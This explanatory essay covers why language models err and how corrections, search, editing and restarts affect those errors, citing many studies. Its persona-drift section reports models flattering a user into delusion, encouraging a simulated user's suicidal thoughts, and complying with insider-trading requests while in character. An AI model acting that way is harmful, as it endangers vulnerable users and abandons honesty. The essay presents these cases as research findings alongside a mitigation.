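A language model trained on the sentence "B's mother is A" may be unable to answer "Who is A's son?" Researchers call this the reversal curse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares how models perform when the same facts are in their weights and when they are in the context. It mainly uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024.

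One set of facts described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film "A Journey Through Time". For half of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description of one of these celebrities and asked the model to pick the name from four options. The model was almost always right when the researchers put the whole set of facts into the context, but its accuracy was close to zero when they trained it on the facts instead. The trained model did worse than guessing, which would have scored about 25%, because it preferred the names of the other celebrities, which it had seen after a description in training.

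Training on "Daphne Barrington, the director of…" makes the description more probable after the name, but it doesn't make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the context instead, the model can start from either half and look up the other. Even strong models show traces of this asymmetry with real facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the order in the article.

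The advantage of having the material in the context was smaller for invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the context hardly helped when Lampinen and colleagues asked about categories of which the model had read only a single fact. Training worked better when the facts belonged to a larger structure. A model that learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can also use the wings to infer that an eagle is a bird.

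Developers can work around the reversal curse by having a model write out the reversed facts while the originals are in its context, then training on the reversed versions as well. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, this worked about as well as keeping the facts in the context, and sometimes better. Other remedies change the training method so that the model has to predict each name as well as each description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internals of models trained this way and found signs that they had stored the two directions as separate entries, with little evidence of a single fact that could be read both ways. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that writing out intermediate steps also recovers some reversals, but that keeping the facts in the context still worked best for strict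 reversals.

A user's correction is an in-context edit. The alternative is weight editing, which adjusts some of the model's weights so that it gives the new answer without a reminder. Judging by Lampinen and colleagues' results, an edit that makes "1879" the likely answer to "When did the Tay Bridge fall?" might leave the model unable to answer "Which Scottish bridge fell in 1879?" The researchers used ordinary training, though, so their results don't show how well a precisely targeted edit would do.

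The model can therefore reason in several directions from a correction typed into a conversation. A correction in the weights lasts longer, but the model may be able to use it only in the form it learned, unless the developer also trains the model on what follows from the correction.

### Search and tools

In all these experiments, somebody had to notice the error or supply the missing fact. Retrieval removes that requirement because software adds search results to the context, so the model can receive the right date before it answers.

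The effect on errors depends on what the search finds. Let *e* be the model's error rate without search, *s* the chance that the search finds text with the right answer, and *m* the chance that it finds text with a wrong one. Let *u* be the error rate after reading the right text and *v* the error rate after reading the wrong text. If the model does as well as before when the search finds nothing useful, then

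error rate with search = s·u + m·v + (1 − s − m)·e

and search reduces errors exactly when

e > (s·u + m·v)/(s + m)

Suppose, to use made-up but plausible numbers, that search finds the right answer 80% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time, and nothing useful otherwise, in which case the model answers as it would without search. Suppose also that the model errs 3% of the time after reading the right text and 98% of the time after reading the wrong one. GPT-5 got 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong without search, and with these numbers it would get about 14% wrong. But on questions where the model errs only 2% of the time by itself, search would raise the error rate to nearly 8%. On these assumptions, search reduces errors only when the model's own error rate is above about 9%, so it helps most with obscure facts and can increase errors on well-known ones.

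A model's accuracy suffers most when it finds a page with a wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-5.2 answered questions that called for its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. The model had the knowledge to answer most of these questions, but the text in its context overrode that knowledge.

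Older studies found that when pages disagree with each other, models prefer the one that matches their stored knowledge. This helps if a model has stored the right date, but a model that has stored the wrong date, 1887, may find one page that gives the right date and another that gives 1887, and treat the second as confirmation.

A useless page can also do harm. In a 2024 study of six models, adding a passage made the models disregard an answer they had previously given in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Those models are old, and newer ones may be less easily distracted.

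Sometimes the search returns a page on the right subject that doesn't settle the question. Jang and colleagues found this when building their checking system. The medical exam they used comes with passages retrieved for each question, and these settled 42% of the claims that the doctor's explanation had left open. A separate search for each claim, in a different collection, settled 68%. A search on the general topic can therefore leave a model to fill in the particular fact itself, while the sources beside its answer make the answer look checked. This may help explain why methods that bring in outside knowledge repaired only about 20% of the confabulations that Kim and colleagues studied.

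A model can also have the right document and fail to use it. It may cite a page after reading only the short extract in the search results. A long context can also make a model do worse, and Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest sets of documents to an eighth of their size for this reason.

Finally, a model can read a source and misreport it. Jang and colleagues asked models questions about hospital notes that were already in the context, so no search was needed. Even so, 2.8% of the claims in GPT-5.4 mini's explanations, and 14.2% in Llama 3.2 3B's, contradicted either the notes or another claim in the same explanation. These errors are hard for a user to catch because the cited document exists and is about the right patient.

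Tools that calculate avoid some of these problems. A short program can count the e's in "seventeen" without error, and its result enters the context like any other text. The model still has to call the program and then act on the result, and GPT-Live-1 evidently didn't call one for Husk.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models act on feedback that is always correct in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They asked 19 models to write texts that met exact conditions, such as a fixed number of words with certain phrases included. After each draft, a program listed every condition the text still failed to meet, including how many words to add or remove, and the model could revise up to eight times. Averaged over three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, and the small Qwen3 1.7B 17.4%.

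The program supplied everything the model needed, so missing facts can't explain these failures. Size alone can't explain them either, because Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more often than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. When Llama and Qwen3 14B began with the same drafts on the word-count task, Llama finished 76% of them correctly and Qwen3 14B only 17%. In 85% of the failed word-count runs, the model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft at least once.

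The experiment tested conditions on length, not facts about the world, and a model that is bad at adding seven words may still be good at replacing a date. But the experiment does separate finding an error from repairing it. Search, tools or an attentive user can find the error for the model, but the model still has to repair it, and the strongest current models are far better at that than the small ones.

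### Is supplied text a form of grounding?

Grounding in the sceptics' sense requires perception or action, so a pasted encyclopedia entry doesn't provide it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would class the entry as a connection to a store of knowledge, which they don't think is enough for grounding. Bouyamourn, however, accepts an encyclopedia as evidence. In this weaker sense, where grounding means relying on checked sources, a supplied text grounds an answer if the source is sound and the model reports it faithfully.

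The experiments suggest that correction doesn't need the stronger kind. "Femp" and "glon" are invented words, so nobody could connect them to anything by perception or action. Yet when the model had "femp are more dangerous than glon" in its context, it could often infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. This goes beyond repeating the user's words, and it counts against the premise that text can't serve as a check on other text. But since femp don't exist, it doesn't support the view that the model has made contact with the world.

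Some tools come closer to what the sceptics asked for. A model that runs its own code and reads the error messages has something like the partial grounding that Bender and Koller allow for unit tests. A model connected to a sensor on the kitchen window could check whether the window is open without relying on the user. The reading would still arrive as text, but it would change when someone opened the window. If the model could also close the window and check the sensor again, it would have a limited form of both perception and action.

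## Why do errors return or multiply as a conversation goes on?

When a user corrects a model, the correction enters the context, but the mistake stays there too, and the model computes every later answer from both. Suppose a model has said that the first Tay Bridge, which opened in 1878, fell in 1887. If the user asks how long the bridge stood, the model subtracts and answers nine years, though the bridge stood for less than two. The subtraction is correct, so the second error comes entirely from the first. If the user then corrects only the date, the nine-year figure stays in the context, and the model has to infer, without being told, that the figure depended on the date.

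### Defending the first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed errors multiplying within a single reply. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long since replaced, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

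When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a new conversation, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had used to justify wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call these claims snowballed hallucinations.

Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No". Testing whether a number is prime takes more steps than the network can carry out while computing one token, so that first word is partly a guess. Once "No" is in the context, a factorisation is likely to follow, because people who write that a number isn't prime tend to give its factors next. The model then writes something in the form of a factorisation, whether or not it is correct.

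The 87% figure probably overstates how well GPT-4 recognizes its own errors, because the researchers asked the models to recheck only false claims. But whatever the exact percentages, a model can assert something in one context and deny it in another.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors. They made none on the senator questions, and they erred on at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. When GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Many current models write out their reasoning by default, so they should commit to a guess less often, but an early mistake in the reasoning can still cause later ones.

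*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a related effect, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the model's association with the false output. A user who writes "No, it was not 1887" repeats the wrong date and so might reinforce it. The experiments did not measure whether such corrections do harm, but stating the right date at least gives the model an alternative to continue from.

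### Three turns with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make unsupported claims as a conversation continues. It used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. After each of the first two replies, another model read the conversation and asked a follow-up question, for three turns in all. Outside coding, the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up a sample of the claims.

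The judge counted a claim as a hallucination if the citation was wrong in any detail or the source didn't fully support the claim. This definition is much broader than usual, since it includes true statements cited with the wrong page number, so the rates are high. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on had rates of 54% and 38%. Both models date from late 2025.

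In law, research and medicine, the rate rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong citations reappeared in later turns. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 wrong first-turn references (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Five of the seven models compared repeated fewer than one in ten.

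Repeated references therefore can't account for much of the rise in most models. The follow-up questions may explain some of it, since they were about more specific details of the same subject. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. A detailed follow-up may be about something the model knows only partly, where it tends to guess.

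The coding results fit this explanation. The share of replies with a non-existent package, function or argument fell as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to narrower requests, since a conversation might begin with building a whole program and end with repairing one function. Errors apparently depend on what the user asks at each turn as well as on what the model has already said.

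Web search removed most of the invented sources. On the research questions, it cut Claude's faulty references from 39% to 7% and the claims its sources didn't support from 84% to 30%. GPT-5.2's unsupported claims fell only from 74% to 52%. Reasoning had a less predictable effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 29% at the low setting, then rose to 34% at medium and fell to 26% at high. Claude's stayed at about 45% at every setting. More reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more claims, each of which could be wrong.

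### The same task in pieces

Researchers have to keep the task the same to separate the effect of a conversation from the difficulty of its questions. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 tasks of six kinds, including programming, maths and summaries. They compared giving the model the whole task in a single message with having a simulated user reveal it piece by piece.

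In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 of them melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to discard that answer and redo the calculation while its old solution is still in the conversation.

All 15 models did worse when the information came in pieces over several messages, by 39% on average. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance. In the longer conversations, the models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those early attempts. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the information was split over only two turns.

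The models could still do the tasks. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times, and a model's best runs were only about 16% worse in conversation. But the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so whether a conversation went well depended heavily on chance. Setting the temperature to zero did not fix this, because one different token early on could change the rest of the conversation.

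They also tested whether repeating the information helps, using two OpenAI models that are now old and four of the six kinds of task:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each new piece with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
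| Pieces over several turns, then all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss. The final message then contained the same information as the one-message list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The most likely reason is that the earlier conversation, including the model's premature answers, remained in the context.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban and his team retested current models, the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. It notes that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect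 of the conversation, because its judge couldn't see the evidence from earlier tasks.

### Blanking out the model's replies

If a model's earlier replies cause its later errors, removing those replies should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations from experiments like Laban and Hayashi's, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The five models included the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

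Among the tasks with a clear right or wrong result, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The share of successes therefore rose modestly, from 69% to 75%. Some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs.

The gain came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context. In a sample of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original, and scores improved just as much as with the single word.

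But the replies also contained useful work. Blanking them raised scores by 22 points out of 100 on tasks that involved calling software functions, but lowered them by 13 on programming tasks, where a later answer may well build on earlier code. Blanking the replies also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 15 points. When the researchers blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, they found at least one harmful reply in 64% of them, though most replies made no difference. A reply's recency hardly predicted whether it was harmful.

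In ordinary conversations, the full text of a model's earlier replies often seems to add little to the quality of its later answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) replaced those replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange, and found that answers were often as good as with the full conversation. More than a third of the users' messages in its sample made sense without any context.

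Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss in performance to misunderstandings about what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. This is compatible with the blanking experiment, because an early reply can commit the model to a wrong guess about the user's intentions. The loss is not an unavoidable result of taking turns, because training can reduce it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to hold back its answer until it had all the information, which raised its score on tasks revealed piece by piece from 45% to 72%.

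### Repairing the text instead of arguing with it

Laban and Hayashi's simulated user supplied missing information but never pointed out a mistake. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, studied repeated correction and describe three ways it can fail:

- The model damages something that was right.
- It ignores the feedback and repeats the error.
- It makes the requested change but introduces new errors in what follows.

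The experiments measured these failures on logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house and what they drink. Three small open models tried each puzzle over ten turns. After each attempt, a program named up to four wrong entries and gave the right ones, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice".

The models kept more than 90% of their correct entries from one attempt to the next, but even at 95%, a model with 20 correct entries would get one of them wrong each turn on average. They became worse at accepting corrections as the conversation went on, with the sharpest drop between the fifth and ninth turns, even though each correction stated the right entry. They also became worse at working out what else had to change, and eventually fixed fewer than 10% of the wrong entries that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

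Choi and colleagues instead propose editing the faulty passage in the model's own answer, deleting whatever depended on it, and letting the model continue from there. The text it continues from then contains neither the error nor a complaint about it. In the Tay Bridge example, the user would change 1887 to 1879 in the answer, delete the figure of nine years, and have the model finish the sentence.

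Qwen2.5 7B at first answered 10% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score rose to 46% after nine rounds of ordinary feedback, compared with 69% after nine rounds of editing. On competition maths, it rose from 55% to 86% with feedback and to 93% with editing.

Part of this gain came from GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that stood in for the user and added some of its own text to the answers when it edited them. To control for this, in a third condition Qwen received the same kind of edited answer as a new message, with the whole conversation still in the context. It then scored 61% on the science questions and 86% on the maths. The edited text therefore accounts for most of the gain in science but none in maths, where the whole improvement came from continuing directly from the edited answer without the old conversation.

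Fifteen researchers also used the methods to improve summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing above ordinary feedback on all five questions and found it much less tiring. They complained that with ordinary feedback, the model repeated mistakes after correction and undid changes they had already accepted. They most liked combining the two, using messages to restructure the text and direct edits to fix details. The study was small and used one mid-sized model. Choi and colleagues could not test the large commercial models because most providers don't let users have a model continue from an edited answer.

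### Object, edit or start afresh?

A user of an ordinary chat product has three practical options, which differ in what they leave in the context.

Objecting to an error takes the least effort and keeps the whole conversation in context, both the error and the useful parts. It is a reasonable first choice for a single mistake in otherwise good work, especially if the model is strong and the user states what is wrong. If the model repeats the error after a clear correction, a third or fourth objection seems less promising, because by then the context contains several versions of the wrong answer.

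Some products let users edit one of their earlier messages and get a new reply from that point. Editing the question that led to a wrong answer removes that answer and everything after it from the model's input, but keeps the earlier conversation. A user who got 1887 could change the question to "When did the first Tay Bridge, the one that opened in 1878, fall?" This adds a useful detail without requiring the user to know the right date. Editing is probably the best choice when the user can identify a single point where the conversation went wrong.

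A new conversation starts without anything from the old one. Laban and Hayashi recommend starting one when a model has got lost, and putting all the requirements into one message. They suggest asking the model in the old conversation to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into the new one. The user should read that summary first, because the model may have mixed its own assumptions with what the user said. The user also needs to copy over any working code or good draft, or the model will lose the help it got from its earlier replies.

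None of these experiments compared the three options on the same errors, so the ranking is inferred from what each option leaves in the conversation. Removing a wrong answer can't supply a fact the model never stored.

### After the conversation ends

A new conversation starts with the same model weights and without the correction, so an error can return even after a user has successfully corrected it.

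Memory features can carry information from old chats into new ones, so a new conversation in a product that has them is not entirely fresh. They can preserve a correction, but a background process that summarises old chats might also save an error nobody noticed, or record that the user discussed the date without recording which date was right. These are possibilities, not measured failures. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat at least keeps new mistakes out of memory.

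Getting a correction into the model's weights takes several more steps. The developer has to select the conversation for training and check that the user was right. Users also insist on falsehoods, and training on every objection the model accepted would teach it to give in. The training then has to outweigh other texts that repeat the mistake and overcome the reversal curse. Finally, the developer has to release the new version.

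A user who wants other people to get the right date may do more good by correcting a web page that has it wrong. Models that search the web can read the corrected page straight away, and developers may include it in the training data for later models.

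## Can loops, gibberish and strange personas be stopped by talking?

Besides getting facts wrong, a language model may produce gibberish, repeat itself until something stops it, or write as a character nobody asked for. These failures have different causes, though they may look alike to a user. Whether a message to the model can help depends on the cause.

Something can go wrong in the computer's arithmetic, in the model's weights or in the text the model reads, and the user can change only the text.

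### Wrong arithmetic

On the evening of 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots of nonsensical answers. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI announced at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time that it was investigating, and said seven minutes later that it had identified the problem.

OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), traces the nonsense to a change meant to improve the service. The change introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses numbers that stand for tokens, so it chose slightly wrong numbers. More technically, some inference kernels, small programs that carry out the network's arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results on certain configurations of chips.

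Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so a slightly wrong number can stand for an unrelated word. Each wrong word then becomes part of the context, and the model computes the next word from text that already makes less sense.

A user who replied "That's gibberish" was sending more text into the same faulty calculation. Trying again might have worked if, by luck, the new request reached chips with a different configuration. OpenAI ended the incident by replacing the faulty software. Its status page listed ChatGPT as normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice (Gizmodo gives a time nine hours later).

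According to OpenAI, a fault in the calculation caused the gibberish. The weights presumably held the same facts throughout, so missing knowledge was not the cause. Nor did the gibberish prove that ChatGPT understood nothing, since it was answering normally again the next day.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* described a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. One was the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which these models read as a single token. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, a thread from the same month, people who asked models to repeat the string reported that ChatGPT very reliably said "distribute" and that an older OpenAI model just as reliably said "disperse".

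Many of the tokens gave varying results even at temperature zero, where the results should in theory be the same each time. Rumbelow and Watkins also report that the models reliably insulted Watkins.

The usual explanation is that developers choose the tokens before training, by looking for strings that occur often in a body of text that differs from the training data. If one of those strings hardly ever appears in the training data, training does little to adjust the weights that represent it. The token is still in the model's vocabulary, but what the network computes from it is close to arbitrary.

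Developers can look for such tokens in advance. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a large model, describes counting how often each of 131,072 tokens occurred in the training data. Many never occurred, including the numerals of Indian scripts. In text written in those scripts, the developers replaced about 4.7 million ordinary digits with the matching native ones, so that every native numeral occurred often enough for the model to learn it.

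Someone who gets "distribute" and replies "No, I said SolidGoldMagikarp" puts the same untrained token into the context again. Spelling the string with hyphens should work better, because the program then splits it into other tokens that the model has learned, but the fault remains for anyone who types the string normally. On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins added that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, though an older model that OpenAI still offered continued to behave strangely.

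This is closer to missing knowledge than the faulty arithmetic was, because something is absent from the weights. But the missing information is about a string rather than the world. Magikarp is a fish in the Pokémon games, and a model could have learned everything about those games and still misread the token.

### An emoji that isn't there

A glitch token is text that a model can receive but can't interpret. In 2025 users found the reverse problem, where a model represents something clearly but has no way to print it.

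Unicode, the standard list of characters that phones and computers share, has no seahorse emoji, though many people are sure they remember using one. The post *Long time no sea* reports that a much older set of symbols outside Unicode did have one. When users asked for the emoji, ChatGPT's GPT-5 model announced one, printed a different animal, took it back and tried again. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes strings of horses, unicorns and sea creatures. Claude did not do much better, while Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered that no such emoji exists.

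Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, examined such models with the "logit lens", a method that shows which tokens a network would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that the late layers held something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". The network had correctly represented what the user wanted, and the error came at the last step.

In that step the network compares its internal state *h* with a stored pattern *u* for each token *i* in its vocabulary. The better they match, the higher the token's score, and the scores determine the probabilities:

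score(*i*) = *h* · *u*(*i*)

P(*i*) = exp(score(*i*)) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

Real patterns contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first measures how seahorse-like a token is and the second how emoji-like. The network's state is (1, 1), since it is looking for something that is fully both. The word "seahorse" has the pattern (1, 0) and scores 1. A horse emoji at (0.5, 1) scores 1.5, and a tropical fish at (0.6, 1) scores 1.6. A seahorse emoji would have scored 2 and won, but it isn't on the list, so the fish wins. (In practice an emoji may take several tokens, which doesn't change the argument.)

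The probabilities don't reveal that anything is missing. Changing every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they show how a token compares with the others, not whether any of them fits. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang.

Once the program has printed the fish, the fish is part of the context, which the model reads well. The context now has a fish where a seahorse should be, so the most likely continuation is some form of "no, wait". But nothing in the context contradicts the idea that a seahorse emoji exists. The model therefore builds the same state as before, perhaps shifted a little away from fish, and the program prints the next best match. This repeats, with the model correctly objecting to each wrong emoji and then producing another.

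Spicker concludes that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that more factual training wouldn't help, because the fault lies in the output. This seems only half right, because whether Unicode contains a seahorse is a fact about the world, and GPT-5 had it wrong. When the AI vendor Opper asked several models whether the emoji existed, GPT-5 said, without trying to print it, that it did and that users could find it by searching their emoji keyboards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, all newer models, correctly said that there was no seahorse emoji, although they can't print one either.

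So the spiral requires both a false belief that the emoji exists and a vocabulary that can't produce it. The problem is more a wrong fact than a missing one. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that models may learn the belief from training text by the many people who share it, or may infer it, as people do, from all the other sea animals that have emoji. A seahorse emoji was proposed, but it was rejected in 2018.

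The mechanism also suggests which messages would help, though this is a prediction and not a test result. Replying "That's a fish" only repeats what the model has already written several times. Replying "Unicode has no seahorse emoji" would remove the assumption that keeps the spiral going, and the model has all the words it needs to agree. In heise online's example, ChatGPT eventually gave the right answer without help and offered a combination of existing emoji instead.

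### Why a loop is hard to leave

The model's wording changes from round to round in the seahorse spiral, while in a stricter loop it prints the same sentence or paragraph repeatedly. This can happen even if the model has stored nothing false, and the repeated text may be true.

Prediction is enough to explain why a model gets stuck in a loop. Training texts contain refrains, lists and tables, where a line that has just occurred three times has a good chance of occurring a fourth. Each repetition can therefore make the next one more probable. The same tendency to build on earlier text lets an early wrong answer lead to further errors, though a loop adds no new claims.

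Whether a loop ends depends on how the chance of leaving it changes. Let *q*(*n*) be the chance that the model breaks off after the *n*th repetition. The chance that it is still looping after *N* repetitions is

(1 − *q*(1)) × (1 − *q*(2)) × … × (1 − *q*(*N*))

If *q* stays at 20%, the loop lasts five repetitions on average and is practically certain to end. If every repetition instead halves the chance of leaving, from 20% to 10%, then 5% and so on, the chance that the loop is still going never falls below about 65%. Roughly two loops in three would then continue until the program reached its length limit. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model might recover after a few repetitions but not after many.

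The temperature setting matters too. If the program always takes the most probable token, then once repetition is the most probable continuation at every step, the loop will continue until something outside the model stops it. Some randomness gives the model a chance to leave the loop, but it also makes answers elsewhere more erratic.

A user can't stop a looping reply by objecting partway through, because the program reads a new message only after the reply ends. A stop button or a length limit ends the loop. After that, a message can help by giving the model something else to continue from, but the repeated text is still in the context. Deleting the looping reply or starting a new conversation removes the pattern that the model was continuing.

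### How models slip out of character

Some strange output is fluent and coherent but written in the wrong character. A model can imitate many kinds of writer, and post-training narrows these to one helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how firmly three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, keep to that character. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

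They had each model play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They recorded the network's average activity for every role, and again when the model answered as itself. Their measure is the difference between the two:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity in the other roles

Any reply then has a position along this axis. A high position means that the network's activity resembles that of the ordinary assistant.

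To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the activity along it while the model was writing. They told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without a shift, Qwen wrote that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. With a shift away from the assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. This is a hallucination, and missing knowledge can't explain it, since the same weights had just produced the right answer. With a stronger shift, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

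The next experiment tested whether the same movement occurred in conversations where nobody had altered the network. A stronger model played the user and talked with each of the three models being tested about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI, in 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed within the assistant's range during coding and writing but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The drift occurred with each of the three models that played the user.

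In one case study, Qwen was at first cautious about whether it might be conscious, but the user kept insisting that there was more to it. By the end, Qwen told the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. In another case study, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Drift does not always lead to harm. Lu and colleagues put the models into many different roles in a first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, as the "demon" gave more harmful answers than the "angel" although both were about equally far from the assistant.

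### Which messages bring the assistant back

Where a model's reply falls on the axis seems to depend largely on the latest user message, so a late message may still be able to counter drift. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numbers that capture their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

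Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. This is encouraging for anyone trying to talk a model back into character, but the predictions used only the message, so they don't show directly how much including the earlier position would have improved them. They also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. In a long, intense exchange, each message tends to resemble the last, so even a model that responded only to the latest one would stay where it was.

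The kind of message strongly affected whether the models stayed in character. They did so when users requested a checklist, asked technical or practical how-to questions, or wanted edits to a draft. They drifted when users demanded that the model reflect on itself, asked what its existence feels like, requested a particular literary voice or made emotional confessions. One message that caused drift accused the model of "still hedging" and performing a routine about the limits of its training.

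That message is an objection. A user who is disturbed by a strange persona and demands to know what is really going on inside the model is sending the kind of text that tends to make the problem worse. Asking for help with a spreadsheet would probably work better. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the two requests in the same conversation, but one of their case studies comes close to doing so.

The first message told Qwen to act as an information broker who arranges insider trading. Qwen took the role and consistently answered unethical questions. A question about the broker's background moved it further from the assistant persona, while a question about how a hobby trader should research investments moved it back. After enough ordinary questions like the second, it was within the assistant's range again. When the researchers then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of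 the reruns.

Ordinary messages, such as questions about spreadsheets, partly brought the model back without anyone telling it that it had done wrong. It still complied half the time, and the instruction to play the broker was still in the context. This is also a poor remedy for the people most at risk, because someone confiding in a chatbot at a bad moment is unlikely to notice that its character has changed, let alone steer it back.

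The researchers' own remedy works inside the network. Activation capping, as they call it, sets a floor under the model's position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activity at one layer, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along the axis and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position has fallen to 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and lifts the position back to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers applied this at several neighbouring layers at once.

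In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to prompts that impose a bad persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of maths, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional understanding. The settings were chosen for their results on these same tests, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. When the troubling conversations were replayed with the same user messages, the capped Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusions, and the capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress.

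None of the three models is a leading one, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering, so current commercial models may drift less or differently. The users were also simulated, though people read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.
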